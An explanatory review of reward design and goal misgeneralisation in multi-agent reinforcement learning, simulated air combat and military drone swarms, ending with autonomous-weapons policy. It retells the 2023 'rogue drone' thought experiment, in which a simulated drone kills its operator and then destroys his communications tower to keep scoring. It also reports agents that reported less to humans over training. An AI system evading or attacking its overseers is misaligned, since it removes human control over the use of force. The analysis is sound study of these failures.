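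Ad hoc teamwork is the study of agents that must cooperate with partners they have not trained with. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces it to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and a formal definition by Stone and colleagues in 2010. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for the field, notes that teams trained together often settle on arbitrary conventions that break down with new partners. The field also has no standard set of test partners, which makes results hard to compare across papers.

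Agents can learn to adapt to unfamiliar partners. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with 119 people, an agent that adjusted to its human partner's strategy achieved significantly higher team scores than two baselines. But according to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the vast majority of work on ad hoc teamwork assumes that all agents share the same reward. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about which reward best prepares an agent for an unfamiliar partner.

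A set of tests called Melting Pot does vary the reward. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained groups of agents on 21 games for 2 to 16 players. They ran each of three learning algorithms with individual rewards and, except in zero-sum games, again with rewards shared among all the players. They then tested the agents with unfamiliar players in about 85 scenarios, without further training.

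Overall, agents trained on shared rewards did worse than agents trained on their own individual rewards. For two of the algorithms, both kinds did about equally well in the stag hunt with their training partners, but with strangers the shared-reward agents scored closer to random play. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had only learned to cooperate, so partners who did not cooperate could exploit them. In the river-cleaning game, Clean Up, however, only agents trained on shared rewards did significantly better than random.

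The scoring partly explains the overall result. It counts only the rewards of the agents under test, not those of the strangers, who on average earned more when they played with shared-reward agents. In a team with a common objective, the strangers' gains would count too. Many of the games also involve conflicting interests, and Leibo and colleagues trained each version only once per game. Melting Pot is better evidence that shared rewards can make agents exploitable than that individual rewards make them better teammates.

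Another of its tests fills every position in a game with copies of one agent. In a game about chemical reactions, agents trained with one algorithm did well together but badly with copies of themselves, because some had learned specialised roles that needed particular partners. Leibo and colleagues conclude that a division of labour can be efficient but make a group less robust.

### Lost skill or the wrong goal

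After A crashes, B flies to Y without difficulty, so the problem is not poor flying. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes capability misgeneralisation, in which a policy becomes incompetent in new conditions, from goal misgeneralisation, in which it competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. More skill may fix capability misgeneralisation but can make goal misgeneralisation worse.

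B's training can't show which goal it learned. Three different rules would all have sent it to Y while A was at X:

| Rule | A at X | A at Y | A visibly gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Cover the site A isn't covering | Y | X | X or Y |
| Cover the most valuable free site | Y | X | X |

Testing B in the last two conditions would tell the rules apart, but only if B can see where A is. If B doesn't know that A has crashed, it will go to Y even if it follows the third rule.

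No multi-agent study appears to have run this kind of test after the loss of a teammate. Experiments usually report success rates or total rewards, which fall the same way whether agents lose a skill or competently do the wrong thing. Melting Pot comes closest, since its stag hunt agents apparently kept cooperating when cooperation no longer benefited them. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which gave the first explicit examples of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning, notes that multi-agent systems do not fit naturally into its formal framework.

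Varying the training conditions makes it harder for an agent to succeed with the wrong rule. *SMACv2* (2022) added randomised scenarios to the StarCraft benchmark. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) introduced separate tests for new partners and new layouts, so that researchers can tell which one causes a failure.

Random variation may not be enough if the important cases are rare. Suppose A visibly crashes in 1 percent of training missions. A drone that always covers Y averages 15.90, and one that also responds correctly to crashes averages 15.94. The difference is so small that the drone may never learn to respond to crashes. In grid-world tests, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents trained on random variations still learned wrong goals. Agents were more robust when training concentrated on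 situations with high regret (a large shortfall from the best possible score), though they didn't always learn the best policy.

If B always goes to Y, its regret is 0 when A is at X, 4 when A has crashed, and 10 when A is also at Y, because the team then gets 6 and could have had 16. A regret-based method that could vary B's teammates as well as the map would therefore train B first with a partner that had taken B's usual site, Y. Agents can also guard against the wrong thing in value decomposition. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) shows that if each agent prepares for its own worst case, their separate choices may not form the best joint action for the team's worst case. Its method trains the agents' Q-values so that their separate choices do form that joint action.

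## How rewards are written for simulated combat

Researchers who train simulated combat aircraft usually reward each aircraft for a mixture of the team's result and its own flying. The flying terms, called shaping terms, reward things a good pilot would do before the fight is decided. Each of them can conflict with the team's result, like the local reward in the two-drone example.

### Rewarding aircraft for facing the nearest enemy

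Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *DRG-MAPPO*, trained pairs of simulated aircraft to fight other pairs with long-range missiles. At each step, an aircraft receives

r = r_combat + α × r_adv + β × r_threat + r_bound

Both teammates receive the same combat reward, which is positive for winning the fight or destroying an enemy, and negative for losing the fight or an aircraft. The other terms are individual. The threat term penalises an aircraft when a missile is approaching, more heavily as the missile gets closer, and the boundary term penalises it for leaving the combat area. The advantage term rewards it for pointing at its nearest enemy:

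r_adv = (1 − θ/π) × e^(−d/D)

where θ is the angle between the aircraft's direction of flight and the line to that enemy, d is the distance to the enemy, and D is the maximum engagement range.

Suppose enemy X is the nearest to both aircraft A and aircraft B, at 0.4 of the maximum range, and enemy Y is farther away and 60 degrees to one side. The term is 0.67 per step for each aircraft while it points at X. If B turns to face Y, the term is still based on B's angle to X, so it falls to 0.45. Turning lowers B's reward by 0.22α per step wherever A is pointing, and B gets more for facing Y only once Y is closer to B than X is. Like the local reward P, the term does not depend on whether a teammate already has X covered.

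If it takes two aircraft to bring X down, the pointing term and the team reward both favor sending A and B after X. If A can deal with X alone, the team would do better with B facing Y, but the pointing term still pushes B toward X. As in other mixtures of team and local rewards, the shared combat reward can outweigh the pointing term, but Liu and colleagues do not publish values for α or for the combat rewards, so readers cannot work out when it does.

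The term also rewards an aircraft at every step for having an enemy in front of it, and destroying the enemy ends that reward. An aircraft heading straight for X at a fifth of the maximum range gets 0.82 per step. If it destroys X and the next enemy is at four fifths of the range, it gets at most 0.45. The reward for the kill has to make up the difference. The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recover had a similar conflict in their rewards, but the air-combat results don't show aircraft holding their fire for this reason.

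The threat penalty can also work against teamwork. In one fight that Liu and colleagues illustrate, a "supporter" aircraft keeps flying forward to draw enemy fire while the "leader" attacks from the side. The supporter alone takes the penalty for every missile it attracts. This discourages it from acting as a decoy, so the aircraft can learn the tactic only if something else in training outweighs the penalty. One illustrated fight doesn't show how often they learn it.

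Liu and colleagues chose not to reward cooperative behaviour, including focus-fire (several aircraft attacking the same target), because they wanted to avoid over-engineering the reward. They credit the cooperation they saw to role assignment, a model of the relations between aircraft and missiles, and an auxiliary task that trains the network to pick out each aircraft's priority target.

The auxiliary task prompts cooperation more than this description suggests. Its training labels come from a hand-written score that favours enemies nearby and enemies that friendly missiles are already tracking. No reward is given for focus-fire, but the labels teach the network to prioritise a target that a teammate has already attacked. The pointing term can also push both aircraft towards one enemy. When two aircraft converge on the same opponent, an observer can't tell whether they have learned a useful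 tactic or are each following an individual incentive. Liu and colleagues tested the method with some of its modules removed, but they never removed a reward term.

### A thousand points for winning

*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2026) uses the same pointing formula in a similar two-against-two fight. A win scores 1,000, a defeat −1,000 and a draw 0. The reward weights the outcome by 0.3, pointing by 0.4 and the missile penalty by 0.3. A win therefore adds 300 to the reward, while pointing adds at most 0.4 per step.

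Whether the reward for winning outweighs the other terms depends on how heavily the algorithm discounts later rewards. Suppose a win is 500 steps away and the discount factor is 0.99. The win is then worth only about 2 now. A manoeuvre that lowers the pointing term by 0.3 for the next 20 steps reduces the discounted reward by about 2.2, so the aircraft would lose reward overall by making it, even if it turned a certain draw into a certain win. With a discount factor of 0.999, the win would be worth about 180 and the manoeuvre would reduce the reward by only 2.4. Li and colleagues do not state which factor they used, so the published weights alone are not enough to tell whether the reward is aligned or badly misaligned.

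Shaping also affects how their method selects policies. Every 20 training episodes, the algorithm makes five altered copies of the policy, runs ten fights with each, and selects the copy whose aircraft collect the most total reward. If that total exceeds the current policy's by more than 5, the algorithm moves the policy part of the way towards the copy. Ignoring discounting, a copy could exceed this threshold without winning any more fights, by raising both aircraft's pointing terms by 0.1 for 65 steps. But turning one draw in ten into a win would add about 60, so the outcomes of the fights should decide most selections if discounting is light.

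Changing the reward would not be enough to make these aircraft divide the enemies between them. Both use the same network, and each observes only its own state, its nearest enemy and the nearest incoming missile. B cannot learn to attack Y when A is attacking X, because B does not observe A. They may still attack different enemies when their positions give them different nearest enemies.

### Separate rewards for pilots and commanders

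Other designers split the task into levels and reward each level for its own job. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained one set of policies to fight and another to escape in a two-dimensional aircraft simulation. They then froze these policies and trained a commander policy that assigns each aircraft to escape or to attack one of its two nearest opponents.

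| Event | Fighting policy | Escape policy | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying an opponent | 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Being destroyed | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Destroying a teammate | −2 | −2 | No penalty |
| Leaving the area | −5 | −5 | −2 |

The commander and the fighting aircraft are rewarded differently for friendly fire. An aircraft that destroys one opponent and one teammate gets a total of between −1 and 0. The commander gets 1 for the kill and no penalty for the friendly fire itself, although it may lose 1 for the lost aircraft. The commander therefore has less incentive than the aircraft to keep teammates out of each other's line of fire when it gives orders.

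The commander also gets a bonus of 0.1 for an order that suits the situation, such as attacking an opponent that is close and almost straight ahead. It decides separately for each aircraft, and the bonus does not depend on whether a teammate is already attacking that opponent. The bonus can therefore favour sending several aircraft after one opponent, as the pointing term in *DRG-MAPPO* can.

One part of the fighting policy's kill reward seems to work against its stated purpose. Selmonaj and colleagues say it encourages efficient use of ammunition, but the printed formula sets it to the share of ammunition the aircraft has already used, so a kill earns more after more shots. An aircraft that starts with 205 rounds and rockets in total would gain 0.05 from this part for a kill after 10 shots and 0.73 after 150. The code may differ from the printed formula.

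In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), the aircraft move in three dimensions with realistic flight physics and carry only cannons. The commander chooses among three policies: one gets into position behind an enemy, one attacks, and one defends. All three lose 0.1 for each shot and 5 for crashing, leaving the map or being destroyed. The designers trained these policies in one-against-one fights, where an aircraft had no teammates to help or hit, and none of the listed rewards covers friendly fire.

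The attack policy gets between 1 and 10 for a kill, depending on the angle, plus up to 0.05 per step for staying in a good position. With the study's discount factor of 0.995, receiving 0.05 per step forever is worth 10 in total, the same as the best possible kill. An aircraft that could hold a perfect position indefinitely would therefore gain nothing by shooting sooner. In practice, the enemy may escape or gain the advantage, so the aircraft has a reason to shoot. But the reward doesn't account for harm to teammates while the aircraft waits.

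Rewards for a simulated commander also determine how much risk it will accept. In the three-dimensional study, the commander gets 1 to 5 for a kill and −5 for a loss. If an attack must end in one or the other and a kill would earn 3, attacking has a positive expected reward only when the chance of a kill is above 62.5 percent. In the earlier study, where a kill earns 1 and a loss costs 1, the threshold is 50 percent. A human commander might accept worse odds to protect a convoy and refuse much better ones on a reconnaissance flight, but the simulated commander weighs kills against losses the same way in every fight.

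### Changing the reward and counting what happens

The two-dimensional study by Selmonaj and colleagues comes closest to measuring how individual incentives and team results diverge, because they changed the reward and kept the task the same. They trained two-against-two teams on the individual fighting reward, then on each aircraft's own reward plus half its teammate's. Apart from scale, the second reward is equivalent to a team spirit of two thirds in OpenAI Five. The individual reward gave the best results in evaluation, and the half-shared reward gave the worst.

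They suspect a credit assignment problem. Under sharing, the more agile type of aircraft collected more reward and the other type collected less, which they read as a possible sign of lazy agents. If the more agile type's recorded reward now included half of its teammate's, that alone may explain some of its gain. Half-sharing, like team spirit, only changes how individual rewards are weighted, and neither version rewards winning the fight itself.

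In a third version, the aircraft that fired on a teammate and the teammate it hit each lost 2 points. Friendly kills fell, but more fights ended in draws. Selmonaj and colleagues concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire improves combat performance, and kept the original reward.

That conclusion follows if performance means winning. Suppose the extra penalty prevented 5 friendly kills in every 100 fights and turned 8 wins into draws. Someone would choose the penalty only if they were willing to give up at least 1.6 wins for each friendly kill prevented. The experiment shows that the reward controls this trade-off, but choosing between the versions depends on a judgement about the mission's purpose.

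They also tested whether escaping aircraft survived longer with a bonus at every step for keeping their distance. An aircraft more than 13 kilometres from its opponents got 0.1 per step, and one closer than 6 kilometres lost 0.1. In another version, the bonus also required a speed above 600 knots. Aircraft trained only on the penalties survived longest. With the speed bonus, aircraft left the combat area more often, which the simulation counts as being destroyed. The slower type of aircraft couldn't earn that bonus because its top speed was 600 knots.

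Selmonaj and colleagues attribute the poor results to the bonus for keeping a safe distance, which adds up to 2 over twenty steps, enough to cancel the penalty for being shot down. This explanation is incomplete, because an aircraft that is shot down also stops collecting the bonus. But the result is clear evidence that the shaping term made aircraft worse at surviving, even though it seemed to describe the aim of staying away from danger.

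Removing the commander's bonus for well-timed orders had a different effect, either lowering the win rate or barely changing it. Across eight pairs of designs that were identical except for the bonus, the win rate was 4 to 8 percentage points higher with the bonus in four pairs and differed by less than 2 points in the other four. With 1,000 test fights per design, the smaller differences could easily be chance. The comparison does not show how the bonus affected friendly fire, which is neither part of the commander's reward nor included in the commander's test results.

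### What the win rates compare

All four air-combat studies report that their own method won most often.

| Study | Aircraft per side | Main comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2 | MAPPO with and without graph attention, HAPPO, QMIX, IPPO | Peak of 87% in training; average of 69.9% against other trained methods |
| Li and colleagues | 2 | MAPPO, RMAPPO, IPPO and an evolutionary method | About 90% in training |
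| Selmonaj and colleagues, two dimensions | 3 in the main test | One network without a commander | 63.7% |
| Selmonaj and colleagues, three dimensions | 3, 5 and 10 | The same hierarchy trained with PPO; one network without a hierarchy | 90%, 87% and 83%; 88%, 82% and 80% with PPO; 0% without a hierarchy |

The percentages are not comparable between rows because the simulators, opponents and rules differ. Even within a row, the systems compared may differ in more than one way. In the three-dimensional study, for example, the network that won no fights also had no pre-trained flying skills and no gradual increase in difficulty.

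In the two-dimensional study, the network without a commander was trained on a different reward, which included 0.1 per step for staying more than 13 kilometres away from opponents. With the discount factor of 0.95, staying away indefinitely earns a discounted total of 2, as much as the best possible immediate kill. The same kind of bonus had already done badly in the escape tests. Some of the hierarchy's advantage may therefore come from comparing it with a network that was rewarded for avoiding the fight.

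A win rate also doesn't measure how far a team falls short of its best possible score. Suppose the two drones compete against another team that always scores 8, and the higher score wins. The drones score 10 if both cover X and 16 if they split up, so they win every time either way. The local reward loses the team 6 points without changing the win rate. Against a team that always scores 12, two drones at X would lose every time. The win rate would then show that there is a problem, but not its cause, because drones with the right reward and wrong learned values also both go to X.

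Comparing learning methods does not rule out a conflict built into the reward when they all train on that reward. Li and colleagues tested competing methods under identical settings, so any such conflict would affect all of them. The best-performing method might simply be the one that handles the conflict best, or the one least affected because it learns to fly better.

The choice of training opponent also matters. Li and colleagues trained a version of their method against opponents of fixed difficulty, and they attribute its high win rate mainly to overfitting to a single strategy. The definition of a win can also leave out things a commander would care about. In *DRG-MAPPO*, the side with more surviving aircraft wins, so a fight that ends with two survivors against one counts the same as one that ends with two against none.

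In the two-dimensional study, Selmonaj and colleagues watched fights and saw a problem that the win rates had not shown: aircraft under the fighting policy fled the combat area even when their side heavily outnumbered the enemy. They suggest that the aircraft had too little practice in uneven fights. If so, this was a failure of learning, since the reward penalized leaving the area more heavily than anything else.

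None of the four studies scores its trained teams on a mission aim left out of the reward, or checks whether an aircraft's own reward and the team's result rise and fall together when only that aircraft changes its action. The published formulas show that conflicts are possible, but the studies don't measure how often they arise in the trained teams' fights or how much they harm the team's result.

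### Orders and doctrine

Some military research uses a chain of command to bring the team's objective into training. In *Leveraging Organizational Hierarchy to Simplify Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Ustun and Kumar (2024) trained computer-controlled characters for military exercises. The characters had to delay an opposing force until reinforcements arrived. A commander assigned each subordinate one of 116 locations on a map and was rewarded for the delay. The subordinates' goal was to reach their assigned locations quickly while dealing with opponents on the way.

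The commander divides the work, as the designer of the two-drone team did by hand when rewarding A only for covering X and B only for covering Y. Whether the subordinates' rewards match the team's objective now depends on the commander's orders. If the enemy changes route, a subordinate is still rewarded for going to its assigned point, even when it could cause more delay by staying where it is. The team then relies on the commander to notice the change and issue a new order.

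The best teams with a commander earned 89.27 percent of the maximum delay reward, averaged over 20 training runs, and the best teams without one earned 76.37 percent. This measure is more informative than a win rate because it directly measures how far each team fell short of the stated mission aim. Liu and colleagues also varied the rewards to test how closely subordinates should obey, which bears on the conflict between following an order and serving its purpose, but they do not report the results.

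Military doctrine can also guide agents. *Utility of Doctrine with Multi-agent RL for Military Engagements* (Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues, US Army Research Laboratory, 2021) adds a standard army manoeuvre, the envelopment, to StarCraft battles between two teams of eight. One group attacks the enemy from the front to hold its attention while another goes round the side. Some versions only start the two groups in suitable places. Another also moves them along fixed routes until they reach the enemy's sensors, when learning takes over.

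The reward contained no doctrine. The team got 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning, so a complete victory earned 280. Basak and colleagues report that the doctrine-guided teams behaved as intended and outperformed teams that used reinforcement learning alone, which settled on behaviour of little military relevance. The starting positions and fixed routes changed which behaviour the agents found, but the reward for each behaviour stayed the same, so further training would have pushed the agents towards a head-on attack if that had earned more.

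Sharing the reward suits an envelopment, because the group in front takes risks so that the other group can succeed. Agents rewarded individually for kills and survival would have a reason to avoid that role. But this team reward does not penalize the loss of agents. A victory with one survivor earns 280, the same as a victory with all eight, so the agents have no incentive to spare the group in front, even if they can win without sacrificing it.

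### What simulation leaves out

Simulated enemies follow rules that a real enemy may not. In the delaying exercise, opponents slowed to a quarter of their normal speed whenever they met a threat, so a team could learn to delay them by appearing in the right places. In most versions of the envelopment test, the enemy attacked the group that had set off a sensor and ignored the other until it had finished with the first. Both rules make the intended tactic work better than it might against people who can choose how to respond.

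The simulators also provide information that a force in the field may lack. In the two-dimensional air-combat study, all aircraft had perfect information, and a simulator can score a kill the moment it happens. A real aircraft may not know whether its target is destroyed or only damaged, or whether a teammate has already dealt with it. A policy trained in simulation with a reward that depends on such facts may rank its actions wrongly when it has to guess those facts. Selmonaj and colleagues add that their fixed flying policies may adapt poorly to new situations and that they have not yet tested their hierarchy with longer-range weapons.

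*Multi-Agent Coordination for Strategic Maneuver with a Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (Fernandez, Asher et al., 2021), written for the Army Research Laboratory, notes that most simulations keep a team's members and capabilities fixed, so the trained agents may fail when either changes. The survey also distinguishes coordination from cooperation. Researchers can measure coordination, the dependence between agents' actions, but can only infer cooperation, which means that the agents' goals agree. Two aircraft attacking the same enemy may be closely coordinated even if their goals don't agree with the team's.

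Fernandez and colleagues warn that agents that simply act optimally could cause catastrophic losses if the mission changes in an unforeseen way. Testing the agents on their training reward cannot detect this danger, because the designers wrote that reward for the original mission.

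## What follows for military swarms under a commander's intent

Commander's intent is a standard way for armed forces to prepare people for a mission that changes after it starts. US joint doctrine defines it as a clear and concise expression of an operation's purpose and desired end state, and US Army manuals add the key tasks the force must carry out. The accompanying orders set limits, such as areas to stay out of or conditions for opening fire. Subordinates who know the purpose can recognise when a task no longer serves it, and under doctrine they are expected to adapt.

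*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (Defense Innovation Unit, 2026) describes a Pentagon offer of up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for a group of unmanned vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, one of the project's leaders, wanted commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language.

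### Why a fixed score falls short of intent

A team reward G can represent effects and priorities fairly well, but limits badly. Suppose a drone can add 10 to G by taking a shortcut low over a village, and the designer subtracts 50 if anyone there gets hurt. Training then favours the shortcut whenever the chance of harm is below 20 percent. A penalty of 1,000 lowers that threshold to 1 percent, but a large enough gain can still outweigh something the commander meant to forbid. A designer who wants a firm limit can put it in the control software, which then rejects any action that would break the limit, however high the action's Q-value. The team should train with that block in place, because a drone that can't fly over the village may need a teammate to cover the other side.

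G also keeps rewarding a task after its purpose is gone. If the drones watch site X to protect a convoy and the convoy turns back, a drone trained to earn 10 for covering X will stay there. A designer who thinks of this case can write it into G, but commanders state their intent partly to cover cases that nobody foresaw.

Changes in priority are easier to handle. The designer can train the team on many missions with different site values and give each drone the current values along with its observations. The commander can then send new values without retraining the team, as long as every drone receives them.

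Suppose A has learned to cover the more valuable site and B the other, and neither can see where its teammate is. At first X is worth 10 and Y 6. The convoy then changes roads, so X is worth 6 and Y 10.

| Who receives the new values | A covers | B covers | Team result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither drone | X | Y | 16 |
| Both drones | Y | X | 16 |
| Only A | Y | Y | 10 |
| Only B | X | X | 6 |

An order that reaches only half the team does more harm here than one that reaches nobody. G is correct throughout, and each drone does what it was trained to do with the values it has. The drones could wait until every member confirms the new order before acting on it, but then one jammed radio would keep the whole team on the old order.

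### What is public about real swarms

Published accounts of the main trials and deployments describe drones that coordinate through priorities, planning or assigned roles, or they omit the method. None documents drones that learned to work together through rewards. The findings about rewards apply to these systems only if their makers trained the team behaviour.

Dstl, the UK defence ministry's laboratory, announced in September 2026 that the British Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a test bed of eight drones. Two industry teams, one run by BlueBear and the other led by Applied Intuition, supplied competing versions. Dstl calls the method "collective control", and a brigadier involved in the project described true swarms as robots commanded as collaborative groups. Both descriptions are about how the operator commands the drones. Dstl does not specify how the drones divide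 the work, which could be by fixed assignments, a central planner or a learned policy.

More is known about Nemyx, the swarming software of the American company Auterion. On 8 January 2026, in a test in the Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme, it coordinated a leader drone and three attack drones, which struck three simulated tanks almost at once. A narrator in the Pentagon's video said the leader drone identifies what to hit. But according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), Auterion said that one human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software. If Auterion is right, a person still chose the targets, which is the decision that matters most to a commander.

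In *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times, Auterion's head, Lorenz Meier, says that the drones attack targets in order of priority and that if one is lost, another takes over its target. Drone B lacked this response when drone A crashed at the more valuable site. A written rule can supply it without training, but the surviving drones still have to find out about the loss.

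Ukrainian systems in the same account also leave the choice of target to people. With Pasika, made by Sine Engineering, drones fly themselves to an area and circle until an operator tells them to strike targets the operator has identified. In Swarmer's first reported success, a single operator found the target with one scout drone and left the attack to two bombers. The company says it has tested groups of up to 25. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because the radio networks between drones are hard to scale up.

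Scout AI, an American start-up, relies much more on learned models. Jacobs reports in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned a test mission and delegated parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and its drones. The smaller models commanded the software that drives and flies the machines, and one drone destroyed an unarmed truck. Jacobs reports that no human intervened in real time, while Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes a human operator in the loop for supervision. Both accounts can be true if the operator supervised the mission without intervening.

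Scout AI says it retrains general models for planning and perception. No public account describes training the large and small models together on the mission's result, as Avalon-M1's organisation of agents was trained, so they may not have learned as a team. If Scout AI rewarded each model for its own part, the system would resemble the simulated air-combat hierarchies, and the team would depend on the planner's orders. According to Uncrewed Systems, the planner sends out updated intent to keep the machines in line with the commander's objectives, so an update that reaches only some of them is a practical concern.

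The Pentagon is still running a competition for its own orchestrator. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that the department announced in November 2026 that the project was moving ahead. Evaluators run live tests and consider whether each entry reduces the operator's workload and can combine different kinds of vehicle. Results are due after the competition ends. The published criteria don't include whether the group still serves the commander's purpose after the plan fails. But according to Breaking Defense, the guidance for companies requires the software to work with intermittent communications and to show operators realistically what they can and cannot control.

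The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that several defence officials want generative AI in such systems to translate commands and not to control the drones' behaviour. This prevents some failures, but the translation still influences the objective. If a commander asks the two drones to keep watch on X and, if possible, look at Y, software that turns this into values of 10 for X and 6 for Y will send one drone to each site, even if the commander would have preferred both at X. The translation would then create a specification gap, even though the language model did not control the drones.

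### A queue that fails without learning

The reported design of Russia's V2U attack drone shows that drones in a swarm can work against the team's objective even without a reward. According to The Straits Times, each drone's wings are a different colour to mark its place in the attack order. The first drone takes the highest-priority target, the second takes the next, and a drone that sees the one ahead miss takes over that target. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up the order out of turn and cause the drones behind it to do the same.

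The account does not give the exact rule, but a simple version shows how one drone losing sight of another can lower the swarm's score. Suppose four drones face targets worth 10, 6, 4 and 3, every attack succeeds, and each drone attacks the next target after its predecessor's. Together they score 23. If the third drone loses sight of the second and acts as if it were first, it attacks the first target, and the fourth drone follows by attacking the second. The swarm then hits two targets twice, leaves the other two untouched, and scores 16. If the fourth drone had kept its original target, the swarm would have scored 19.

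These drones have no rewards, so if they crowd onto the best targets, selfish rewards are not the cause. Assigning each colour a fixed target would prevent the queue-jumping, but it would also stop a drone from taking over when the one ahead misses. The swarm would become less vulnerable to lost sight and more vulnerable to failed attacks.

### The "rogue drone" of 2023

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London a story that he later said was a thought experiment from outside the military. In the story, a simulated drone earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator refused permission for some strikes, the drone killed the operator. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used. The story spread widely as a report of a real test. Hamilton then said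 he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

The story is therefore a thought experiment, not evidence of how any military system behaves. It describes a specification gap in a single drone, whose score counts destroyed sites but leaves out the operator's authority. If each site is worth 10 points and the operator refuses 30 percent of strikes, silencing the operator gains the drone an average of 3 points per site. Giving the drone 10 points for obeying a refusal removes that gain, but if it gets 12, it does best by choosing sites that the operator is likely to refuse. A drone trained by trial and error would also have to attack its operator in the simulator before it could learn that doing so raises its score, so the designers could look for such attempts in the training records.

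### Directive 3000.09 and its tests

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes the January 2023 version as the first major update. Scharre led the group that drafted the original in 2012. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any type of weapon. Lawfare explains that it sets out when a system with a certain degree of autonomy needs an extra review.

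The directive requires developers to test systems in realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The tests must show that a system completes its engagements within a time frame, area and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A system that cannot do this must break off the engagement or get further input from an operator. If machine learning changes how a system operates, developers must test it again.

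A swarm's reward can discourage the drones from asking the operator for input when they are required to. If G counts only targets and speed, asking lowers G by taking time, and the operator's correction adds nothing to it. Training then favours not asking, even when the drones can recognise doubtful cases. A similar gap in the reward may explain why Avalon-M1's agents reported less to humans as training went on.

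Some swarms do not go through the extra review. According to SOFREP, officials must review a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments are exempt. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review for urgent military need. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

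Systems that attack only targets or specific groups of targets chosen by an operator can also fall outside the review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, gives an example of how unclear this category is. A brigade sends a swarm against a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the swarm may now search the area for individual tanks. If a learned policy determines how the drones divide that search, they may act in ways the commander did not consider when approving the target.

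In June 2026, President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was due in September, but no new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one outsiders can check.

The memorandum also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. A swarm that pursues a badly written G could meet this definition, and it could meet the definition of robustness by continuing to do so under jamming. Controllability, the ability to monitor and correct a system, protects better against a bad objective, but a commander who has lost the link to the swarm can't monitor or correct it.

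### Can a commander predict a swarm well enough?

The strongest argument for delegation is that jamming can make remote control fail completely. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive argues in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine showed AI-enabled weapons to be both useful and necessary, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted systems. Commanders also delegate to people whose every move they can't predict. If a swarm can attack only approved targets, within a set area and for ten minutes, its commander doesn't need to know which drone will attack which target.

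Supporters of delegation can also point to testing. If a swarm completes 300 independent trials without a serious failure, its true failure rate is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Nemyx's reported priority rule is well suited to such testing because an engineer can read it and work out beforehand what it does after each loss.

Critics reply that test results are weak evidence about conditions outside the test. Eight drones have 28 possible radio links between them. If each link can either work or fail, there are more than 268 million combinations, before anyone varies the weather, the targets or the number of surviving drones. Many combinations will lead to the same behaviour, so testers don't need to try them all, but they can't assume that the untried ones are harmless. The figure of 1 percent also depends on conditions occurring as often in use as they did in testing,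 and an enemy who finds a bad combination will try to cause it every time. Li and colleagues found that agents which coped with one kind of disturbance could still fail under another, which supports this objection.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states since 2021 to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes how consistently a system performs technically from how well people can anticipate its actions in a particular operation. A swarm can perform consistently in trials and still surprise its commander, because the enemy and the surroundings affect what it does. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised US directive's definitions and noted that dozens of countries were interested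 in a treaty requiring meaningful human control.

Some of these critics accept some uses of autonomy. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the Red Cross, recommends limiting a weapon's targets and tasks, controlling the environment where it operates, and keeping people able to supervise it. Supporters of delegation rely on similar limits when they argue that a commander needs to predict only the outcome. The two sides disagree about whether those limits still work when the link fails, the targets move, and civilians enter the area.

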